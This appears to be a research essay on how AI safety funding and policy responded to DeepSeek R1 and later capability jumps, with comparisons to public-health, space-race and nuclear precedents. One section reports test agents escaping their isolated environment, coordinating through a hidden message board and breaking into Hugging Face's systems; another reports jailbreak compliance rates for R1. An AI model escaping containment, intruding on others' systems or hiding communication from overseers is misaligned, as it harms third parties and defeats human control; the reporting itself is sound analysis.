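Parts of the AI safety field helped spread that worry. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that seem to have influenced Biden's policy, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for tighter chip controls. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had little reason to invent this part of its account. The risks were already known, since CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study of how people describe AI, includes a warning that belief in an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety.

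Companies used the argument to oppose regulation. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

### Which changes came first

| Change | Date | Timing relative to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul hosts the next summit after Bletchley, without "safety" in its name | May 2024 | 8 months before |
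| Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's AI order | July 2024 | 6 months before |
| Britain publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan | 13 January 2025 | 7 days before |
| Trump revokes Biden's order | 20 January 2025 | Same day |
| Trump orders a plan to secure American "dominance" in AI | 23 January 2025 | 3 days after |
| Vance speaks in Paris | 11 February 2025 | 22 days after |
| Britain renames its institute | 14 February 2025 | 25 days after |
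| The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | 6 months after |

Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's order, so R1 can't have caused the revocation. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, later used R1 to defend the decision, arguing that by issuing the order Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would restrict its own.

Trump ordered the Action Plan four days before the stock market fell, so its central aim was also set before most politicians had reason to think about DeepSeek. His first reaction to DeepSeek was relaxed. When a reporter asked whether it threatened national security, he called cheaper AI "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025).

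France had decided in 2024 to hold a broader summit, which it named the AI Action Summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists its five themes: AI for the public good, work, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". Safety had become part of one theme out of five, a change that began in Seoul, where the declaration put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. However, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu made safety promises at the Seoul summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

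In Paris, Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that he also cautioned European allies against "partnering with" authoritarian regimes. He gave surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples of those regimes' cheap technology. R1 may have made the warning more timely, but Vance's attack on regulation followed the policy Trump had already adopted.

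European leaders were also talking more about growth. In Paris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Mario Draghi had urged Europe to close its technology gap in his report to the Commission the previous September. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Britain's announcement of its institute's new name, which was titled "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change". But the government had already made growth the centre of its AI policy in the Opportunities Action Plan, a week before R1. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan.

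The American Action Plan has the strongest race framing of these texts. Its first line describes AI as a race for worldwide dominance that America has already entered, and the plan calls for a private sector free of "bureaucratic red tape". It also calls for the renamed American institute to test advanced models for national security risks, so some of the earlier safety work continued under a policy focused on winning the race.

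R1 probably influenced politicians' arguments more than their decisions. It gave them a recent, famous example of a Chinese company close behind the leaders, which made it harder to claim that America could slow down without losing its lead. Politicians used the race with China to support different policies. According to Roll Call, some Republicans cited the race in January 2026 to support new coal plants and looser environmental rules, while the Democrat Gregory Meeks used it to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* describes members of both parties who insisted that America must lead but also asked how to balance speed with safety.

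Some measures were direct reactions to DeepSeek. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the US Navy banned its staff from using DeepSeek's products. The Navy was worried about data and security, and the ban had little to do with the wider retreat from safety regulation.

### What studies of official language have counted

Nobody seems to have counted safety and competition terms in official texts before and after R1. In the closest study, *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed policy documents from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They linked terms that appeared within about 15 words of each other and were strongly enough associated, then counted how many other terms each one was linked to.

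In the American texts, "risk" was linked to about 39% of the other terms, the highest share of any term. "Race" and "competition" were not among the five best-connected terms in any of the three places. This is weak evidence against a turn towards race framing. Guo and Zhang combined three years of documents, including Biden's order, so a change in 2025 might not be visible in the combined results. Laws and regulations also use different language from speeches.

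The study is more useful as a warning against measuring attention to AI safety by counting the word "safety". The word was most closely associated with robustness and reliability in the American texts, health in the European texts and stability in the Chinese texts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator's choice between them could change the result.

Company texts are similarly mixed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's use of "safety" in its publications rose fivefold in 2023–2024. In its 2025 comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer. The company wrote these texts for different readers, so the contrast can't show that R1 changed its priorities. A fair test would compare the same kind of document, such as congressional hearings, month by month.

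### Safety tests of R1 and other open models

Because anyone could download R1, researchers could test it without DeepSeek's permission. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek added details about the model's safety after reviewers commented. The company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to an OpenAI model from May 2024. It acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives, and that people could retrain a public model to weaken its safeguards.

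The renamed American institute published tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The tests were useful safety research, but they also supported the administration's case for American technology. By June 2026, *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and treated the open release of those models as a national security threat. Framing AI development as a race can therefore attract funding for safety tests, at least for tests of a rival's models.

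### Chinese safety work after R1

Since R1's release, Chinese officials have emphasized AI more as a source of economic growth, but have also begun to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. In April, the Politburo held its first meeting on AI development and safety since 2018 (*AI Safety in China #20*). In July, China published a global governance plan with detailed safety proposals, though Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

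Much of this had also begun before R1. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a state-backed Chinese institute started its AI safety tests in April 2024. One of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos the day after R1's release, too soon for the release to have prompted the speech. Just Security describes Chinese discussion of frontier risks as growing slowly over years.

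Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, has counted Chinese technical papers on the safety of advanced AI. The first figure comes from its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and the later figures come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to May 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 |
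| June 2025 | about 36 | no figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

Paper output nearly quadrupled in a little over two years, but growth slowed from about 93% a year between the first two counts to about 74% a year between the last two. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 62 papers in April 2026, rather than the 57 Concordia AI found.

These rates are rough because the first count is a six-month average and the others are single-month counts, which conference deadlines can distort. The first interval also includes the five months after R1, so the rates could obscure a quick response. By these counts, Chinese safety research kept growing quickly after R1, but they don't establish that R1 was the reason.

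Universities host 20 of the 28 key groups. Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI, says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for.

Chinese interest in catastrophic risk also has limits. *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

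### Rivalry and talks in 2026

Framing AI as a race may have made Chinese safety advocates' work harder. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that the plan's opening line undercut people in China who wanted safety guardrails. China's own plan, published days later, used the language of cooperation, but Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* argues that it too was a bid for influence over global rules.

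By 2026, American officials were talking about rivalry and safety at the same time. Around May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The United States and China were then considering official AI talks, which Bessent was to lead. According to a news report republished by Senator Banks's office (2026), Trump signed an order that May asking companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, while putting more emphasis on competition with China.

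Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported the launch of an AI dialogue between the two countries on 22 May. That September, it covered a new Chinese safety framework and a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks. A month later, it explained new Chinese export controls on AI technology.

R1 may have strengthened the case both for racing China and for negotiating with it. If China were far behind, the United States would have less reason to fear it and less need for its agreement to any limits. Chinese companies' progress since R1 has made both concerns more pressing, although the US-China talks also followed the incidents of 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he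 gave no details.

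## Whether later capability jumps drew smaller responses

DeepSeek R1 scored lower than OpenAI's o1 on tests of capability, but R1 shook the stock market and o1 had no comparable effect. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests of AI models, is about 140 for R1 and about 143 for the full version of o1, which was released a month earlier.

The response to a jump therefore depends on more than its size. It may also depend on how many jumps people have already seen. The habituation claim is that when two capability jumps are equally large, the later one draws a weaker safety response, whether in money, staff, company commitments or official action. In its simplest form:

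Response = *k* × size of jump × *h*^(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the jump's place in the sequence, *k* is a constant and *h* is a number below 1. If *h* is 0.8, an equally large fifth jump draws 41% of the response to the first (0.8⁴). But a fifth jump 41% as large as the first would draw the same response without any habituation, so testing the claim requires measuring the size of the jumps.

### What psychologists mean by habituation

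*Habituation to pain*, a review of research, defines habituation as a decline in response that comes from repeated stimulation and not from tired muscles or dulled senses. For example, people who move next to a railway soon stop noticing the trains, though they can still hear them. The review traces the first known scientific description of this effect to 1887.

*Learning in Plants* lists the main features of habituation. The response fades faster when stimuli are weak or come in quick succession. It also fades for similar stimuli, and it recovers after a long pause. A strong new stimulus can restore the response to the old one (dishabituation), but this effect wears off if the new stimulus is repeated. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, the response fades faster after each recovery.

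AI releases since 2024 have been frequent, similar and mostly small, which are close to ideal conditions for habituation. But research on habituation is about individual organisms, and a government or charity can stop responding for other reasons.

### Other reasons for a weaker response

Capability jumps have become smaller even though progress has become faster, because companies now spread that progress over more releases. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

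At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points. GPT-4's jump is hard to measure because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but rivals needed a year to catch up, which suggests a lead of around 8 points. If the response were proportional to the size of the jump, a typical new leader would draw a quarter of the response to GPT-4. The total response over a year would still be nearly twice the response to GPT-4.

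Frequent releases also leave officials and journalists less time to respond to each one. A minister can't announce a new institute every seven weeks, and a journalist who covered the last record may skip the next.

Earlier success can have the same effect. People who are already worried can't become newly worried, and a government that has an AI institute doesn't need a second one. Britain's institute responds to a new model by testing it, but a count of new institutes doesn't include that work.

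The remaining explanation is politics. OpenAI previewed o1 two months before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and released GPT-5 about half a year into his second term. A weak official response to either model may be due only to who was in power.

### The main jumps compared

The table covers responses in the six months after each jump. Scores come from the Epoch index, and the gain is measured against a leading earlier model.

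| Jump | Score and gain | News coverage | New safety commitments | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126; gain uncertain, perhaps 8 | No separate count from ChatGPT's | OpenAI's Superalignment team; seven companies' pledges to the White House | Britain directs its taskforce to safety and calls a summit |
| o1, previewed September 2024 | 136 for the preview, up 6 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No count | None clearly linked to it | None clearly linked to it |
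| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150, up 3 on Grok 4 | No count | None clearly linked to it | California passes SB 53, a safety law already under debate |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No figure | No count | Project Glasswing | A US order in May asks companies to share models before release |
| Unit distance result, May 2026 | Unreleased model, no figure | No count | Possibly a $10 million grant for a mathematicians' institute | None clearly linked to it |
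| GPT-6 Astra, by 11 September 2026 | 166, up 2 on Claude Fable 5.1 | No count | OpenAI's August pause, also prompted by the break-in | Too early |
| Riemann hypothesis proof, November 2026 | No figure | No count | Too early | Too early |

The o1 model is the strongest evidence for habituation. Between the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and the full version of o1 that December, the best score rose by about 13 points, probably more than GPT-4's lead, but the response was nothing like that of 2023. However, o1 was strongest at long mathematics and programming problems, which many chatbot users never ask about, and politics had turned away from safety before it came out.

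We can learn much less from GPT-5, because its capability gain may have been small. Its score could plausibly lie between 146 and 158, and Grok 4's between 144 and 154, so GPT-5's 3-point gain over Grok 4 is well within the margin of error.

The measurements for 2026 are worse. METR, the testing organisation, estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours, and it had no result for GPT-5.5. A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but puts it 3 points behind Claude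 Fable 5.1 on software.

The largest gap is in data on news coverage. Nobody seems to have counted articles about all these jumps using the same method, so it is impossible to say whether GPT-5 got less coverage than GPT-4, or how much less.

The six-month windows also overlap. Those for Claude Mythos Preview and the unit distance result both include July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Any general increase in official activity that autumn could count as a response to all three events.

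### Responses grew in 2026

Coefficient Giving was on course to nearly triple its AI safety grants in 2026, which suggests that people had not simply become used to AI progress. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from that year. In explaining the increase, it mentioned the Hugging Face break-in only to describe a grantee's work on the investigation.

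The charity was responding partly to the accumulated progress of many small releases, though it was also preparing for new donors. Its response is some evidence that specialists had not become used to advances in capability, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

Claude Mythos Preview also drew a practical response from software companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious security flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. The model itself probably found many of these flaws, and most of the people who fixed them work outside the AI safety field. Still, this was a large reaction to a new capability that had not yet caused a public disaster.

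### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models that had fewer safeguards than its products. Some of the test problems may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck on them escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, for answers. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity.

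Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed OpenAI's role on 21 July. The scale became public only in late August. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. People had previously assumed one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

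OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI also admits that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know about the agents' message board or understand the messages.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the incident as the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish without human direction. A release shows what a model can do when asked. The break-in also showed that the models' makers had failed to contain them, which is a separate reason for alarm.

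### The political and legal response

Calls for regulation began within a day. A member of Congress calls the news "extremely alarming" in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate. Their letter, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), calls the break-in a "historic inflection point". House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent OpenAI questions the same day.

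The pressure continued into October. On 31 August, OpenAI answered Rep. Casar, whose office called the answer "insufficient" because the company had not released the agents' logs. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At its first meeting, in October, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents.

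California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of being a "public nuisance", a term in state law for conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

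OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". If there were 80, most drew no lawsuit, so an incident doesn't guarantee a strong response either.

These steps put pressure on OpenAI, but none directly funded safety research or created a new institute. A court order could eventually force the company to hire more safety staff.

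### Safety groups' election spending

Money for candidates grew too. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 American elections by mid-October. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million and is supported by technology workers.

Their main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums). It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and reported no new donations for the latest quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million after a revolt by OpenAI's staff. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, attribute its troubles mainly to its failure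 to foresee the year's incidents with rogue AI and the backlash that followed.

The donors, however, told Curi they mainly feared that industry money would silence candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, decided to give after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning. He did not want a repeat of the 2024 elections, when the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily. On this account, the $48 million was largely a reaction to industry money. The break-in probably made regulation an easier cause to campaign on, but it can't explain donations made before July. Much of the money paid for campaigning, so it is a poor measure of growth in research or policy staff.

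### Had people stopped reacting, or had concern built up?

One interpretation is that people have grown used to releases and now react only to harm. This fits the lack of official action after GPT-5 and the mathematical results of May, as well as the American polls, in which overall concern has barely changed since 2023 despite a long run of better models.

However, some institutions can respond only to harm. An attorney general can't easily sue a company for releasing a model that has hurt nobody, and Congress investigates events more readily than trends. Lawsuits and inquiries would therefore cluster around incidents even if officials found every release alarming.

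The other interpretation is that years of capability jumps had built up concern, which the break-in turned into action. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found views of AI becoming more negative in March, four months before the break-in. FedScoop likewise describes OpenAI's disclosure as adding to existing worries. Dozens of groups were also able to agree on a letter in ten days because they already existed and already wanted federal oversight, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

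Research on campaign messages gives each interpretation some support. Before the full extent of the break-in was known, the polling firm Engagious (2026) tested the argument that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. So warnings about capability had failed to persuade much of the public, and an actual incident could still persuade more people. But people supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so much of the demand for regulation already existed.

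Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. That period includes GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview, rising fears about jobs and the break-in, so the increase fits either interpretation.

The build-up interpretation is somewhat better supported, mainly because the donors and campaigners who mattered most were active before July. Both interpretations can also be true, each of different people. Specialists seem to have kept responding to capability, while many voters and officials paid attention only once there was a victim and a culprit.

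If only harm gets a response, the AI safety field can't count on more capable models to bring it support and has to wait for something to go wrong. One of the investigators of the break-in wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this warning shot "might be the last one we get".

### Evidence that could settle it

The most promising evidence is a survey with two rounds from before the disclosure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 Americans the same questions about AI in February and March 2026, and again between 16 June and 19 July. A third round could show whether concern was already climbing or jumped only after the break-in. The center also breaks down the results by how much people use AI. If concern had been building with each release, it should have risen most among heavy users, who had seen the most releases. The rise should differ little between heavy and light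 users if people react only to harm.

An experiment could test this more directly by randomly assigning people to read about a capability jump, a break-in, both or neither. If jumps build up concern that incidents then bring out, reading about the break-in should have a larger effect on people who also read about the jump. If people react only to harm, the effect should be the same whether or not they read about the jump. But a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for four years of releases, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence against a buildup of concern.

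Internal records from governments and donors, such as drafts of bills, grant proposals and budget requests from before 21 July 2026, would show how much of the later response people had already prepared.

The next large capability jump that harms nobody may be the best test of whether the break-in worked as dishabituation. If it did, releases should get a stronger response than they did in 2025, at least for a while. The first candidate is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came four months after the break-in, but it is an imperfect test because few people think of a mathematical proof as dangerous. Its six-month window runs until May 2027.

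## What other fields show about funding after a shock

AI safety has had substantial money for only about ten years, which is too short to show whether growth after a shock lasts. Public health has a longer record. Since 2001, the United States has put new money into preparing for disease outbreaks after four alarms, and its budgets show how much of each increase remained.

### Panic and neglect

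In 2015, as the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was subsiding, the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said that the response to pandemics is always "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness took up the phrase in *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), which described governments as "throwing money and resources at the problem when a serious outbreak occurs" and neglecting preparation once the headlines moved on.

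The group, which the World Bank had set up, thought the main difficulty was that successful preparation has no visible result. A health minister can open a clinic but can't point to an epidemic that never happened. Donors also lose interest or change their priorities. Cost alone doesn't explain the neglect, because the group estimated that a country with a reasonably good health system could prepare better for less than $1 per person a year.

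The group therefore wanted most countries to pay from their regular budgets instead of relying on aid. It also wanted the International Monetary Fund and investors to consider a country's exposure to outbreaks, so that finance ministers would have their own reason to spend. The group had hopes for insurance too, and the World Bank had just created a scheme to pay poor countries quickly in an outbreak. The scheme paid out about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world. The bank closed it the following year.

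### American budgets after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The table shows how much the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then budgeted for civilian biodefence, which covers preparation for biological attacks and much of the preparation for natural outbreaks. US budget years begin in October of the previous calendar year, so the 2001 budget year ended just before the first anthrax case became public.

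| Budget year | HHS biodefence, $ million | All civilian biodefence, excluding Project BioShield, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 324 | no yearly figure |
| 2002 | 2,980 | no yearly figure |
| 2003 | 4,035 | no yearly figure |
| 2004 | 3,704 | no yearly figure |
| 2005 | about 3,870 | no yearly figure |
| 2006 | 4,132 | 5,840 |
| 2007 | 4,069 | 5,486 |
| 2008 | 3,993 | 5,455 |
| 2009 | 4,360 | 6,001 |
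| 2010 | 4,068 | 5,654 |
| 2011 | 4,150 | 5,734 |
| 2012 | 3,924 | 5,560 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 3,986 | 5,857 |

The figures up to 2004 come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and those from 2006 come from Sell and Watson (2013), *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*. Sell and Watson give only a combined total for 2001 to 2005. Subtracting the center's figures for 2001 to 2004 from that total leaves about $3,870 million for 2005, which is close to the figures for 2004 and 2006, so the two counts seem compatible.

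HHS's biodefence budget grew twelvefold in two years and then stayed near $4 billion for a decade. This is a clear step change, but prices rose by about a quarter between 2003 and 2013, so the same budget bought about a fifth less by the end.

The letters arrived weeks after the attacks of 11 September, so they were not the only cause. Some of the ideas also predated the attacks. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* recounts that President Bill Clinton pushed for better defences in 1998, reportedly after reading a novel about bioterrorism. Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously. A 2006 law confirmed HHS as the lead agency in health emergencies and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), renewed two grant programmes, one for state and local health departments and one for hospitals.

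The money may also have lasted because programmes that were useful in ordinary years had more people to defend them. Sell and Watson separate programmes that serve only biodefence, such as anthrax vaccine research, from those with other uses, such as basic research on infections. Excluding BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs, spending on the first group fell by 29% between 2006 and 2012, from $671 million to $478 million. Spending on the second fell by only 2%, from $5.17 billion to $5.08 billion.

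The grants that states and hospitals depended on did worse than the total. State and local health departments received roughly $940 million in 2002 and, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), $735 million in 2026. That is less than half as much after inflation. The budget line that includes hospital grants fell from $515 million in 2003 to $305 million in 2024 (Trust for America's Health, 2024). Trust for America's Health campaigns for larger health budgets, but *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) also found that the hospital programme's budget shrank consistently between 2003 and 2018.

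### Flu, Ebola and COVID-19

After the flu pandemic of 2009, Congress approved about $7.7 billion in emergency money. The table omits this money because Sell and Watson excluded funds meant only for pandemic flu. Their grand total still peaks in 2009, at $8.2 billion, because it includes $2.2 billion for BioShield that Congress had promised years earlier. HHS's regular biodefence budget fell from 2009 to 2010.

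Congress approved another $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. In 2016, while Congress argued over money to fight the Zika virus, the government moved about $500 million of unspent Ebola funds to that effort. The regular budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, rose by about 5% after inflation in 2016 and lost most of that gain in 2017. State health departments also shrank, from about 98,900 full-time staff in 2016 to 91,500 in 2019, according to Trust for America's Health (2020). Congress then cut the CDC's preparedness budget from $858 million to $850 million for 2020, just before COVID-19 reached the country.

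The emergency response to COVID-19 was far larger. A single law in March 2020 gave the CDC $4.3 billion and provided $27 billion for vaccines, drugs and emergency stockpiles. But the CDC's regular budget fell slightly after inflation. In 2024 prices, it went from about $9.3 billion in 2020, which Congress had set before the pandemic, to about $9.2 billion in 2024.

The contrast between one-off and regular funding is clearest in the CDC's programme for reading the genes of viruses and bacteria. In 2021 it received over $1.7 billion in one payment, more than 40 times its regular annual budget of $40 million.

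COVID-19 did leave a lasting increase in funding for medical products. Congress gave three programmes about $2.95 billion in 2026 to develop, buy and store vaccines, drugs and supplies for emergencies, up from about $2 billion in 2020. That is a rise of nearly half, well above inflation. The companies that sell these products to the government can lobby for the programmes that buy them, but a county's disease investigators have no companies to lobby for them.

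Governments didn't spend all the emergency money. A 2023 law cancelled some unspent funds, and in March 2025 HHS announced that it would take back about $12.4 billion more from pandemic-era grants (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026, *Ready or Not*). Courts blocked the cancellations in the states that sued, but the cases were still unresolved at the end of 2025.

President Donald Trump then proposed cutting the CDC's budget for 2026 by about half. Congress refused and kept it almost level, at $9.2 billion. Twenty-five years after the anthrax letters, the programmes that followed them still had enough support to survive an attempt to shrink them. But an agency can lose much of its capacity even when its budget stays level. By May 2026 the CDC had about 28% fewer staff than in late 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened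 U.S. Public Health System* (2026). Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025) reports that hospital preparedness money arrived almost three months late in 2025.

### The Pandemic Fund

The main new international source of money after COVID-19 is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts to help poorer countries prepare for pandemics. It started in 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges, though campaigners said $10.5 billion was needed, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. Devex reported that two years later the fund was seeking at least $2 billion more and had secured $982 million.

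By March 2026, donors had committed nearly $3 billion to the Pandemic Fund. The fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) describes a portfolio of $11.5 billion across 128 countries, but the fund's grants make up only $1.4 billion, or 12%. The rest comes from the countries themselves and other international bodies, some of which might have spent the money anyway. Countries have asked for over six times as much as the fund had to give.

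The fund has outlasted the panic and is still making grants, including about $500 million in February 2026. Political commitments to pandemic preparedness have been easier to obtain than money. World leaders renewed theirs at the United Nations in September 2026, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026).

### Sputnik and the space race

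Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is the closest of these precedents to a capability shock. The Soviet Union put it into orbit on 4 October 1957. It harmed nobody, and specialists knew that both superpowers were planning satellites.

Congress created NASA within ten months of Sputnik's launch and approved about $1 billion for education in science, languages and related subjects. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959, and reached nearly $500 million by 1968. NASA's spending rose from about $150 million in 1959 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4% of all federal spending.

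NASA's spending then fell to $3.3 billion in 1975, a drop of about two-thirds after inflation. The decline began three years before the first Moon landing, when NASA had already paid for much of the equipment and the Vietnam War was straining the budget. The United States had also begun to overtake the Soviet Union in space, so there were fewer Soviet triumphs to alarm Congress. Despite the fall after 1966, the gain since 1957 was large and lasting. NASA had over twenty times as much money in 1975 as in 1959, without adjusting for inflation.

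Sputnik explains only part of the increase in funding. The largest increases came after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961 and President John F. Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing the following month. Most of the money went towards catching up with the Soviet Union. In 1961, Congress created a separate agency for arms control and authorised up to $10 million for it, while NASA spent over $700 million that year.

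### Three Mile Island and the reactor owners

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. By December 1979, American power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all their nuclear plants. By 2010, INPO had about 400 staff and a yearly budget of about $100 million, and it still operates.

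INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant. The owner's chief executive sees the grade alongside other companies' grades, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of its peers. The industry's own insurer also considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages staff to admit mistakes but makes it hard for outsiders to judge its work.

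The companies kept paying because each could suffer for another's mistake. One accident had turned the public against every reactor in the country, and a second might have closed them all. Federal law also requires all reactor owners to share the cost if damages from an accident at any one reactor exceed its insurance. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other". The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 reminded them of the danger.

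INPO needed no law of its own, but federal regulation supported its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a reactor down, so companies also had reason to fix problems before the government found them.

### When a large donor leaves

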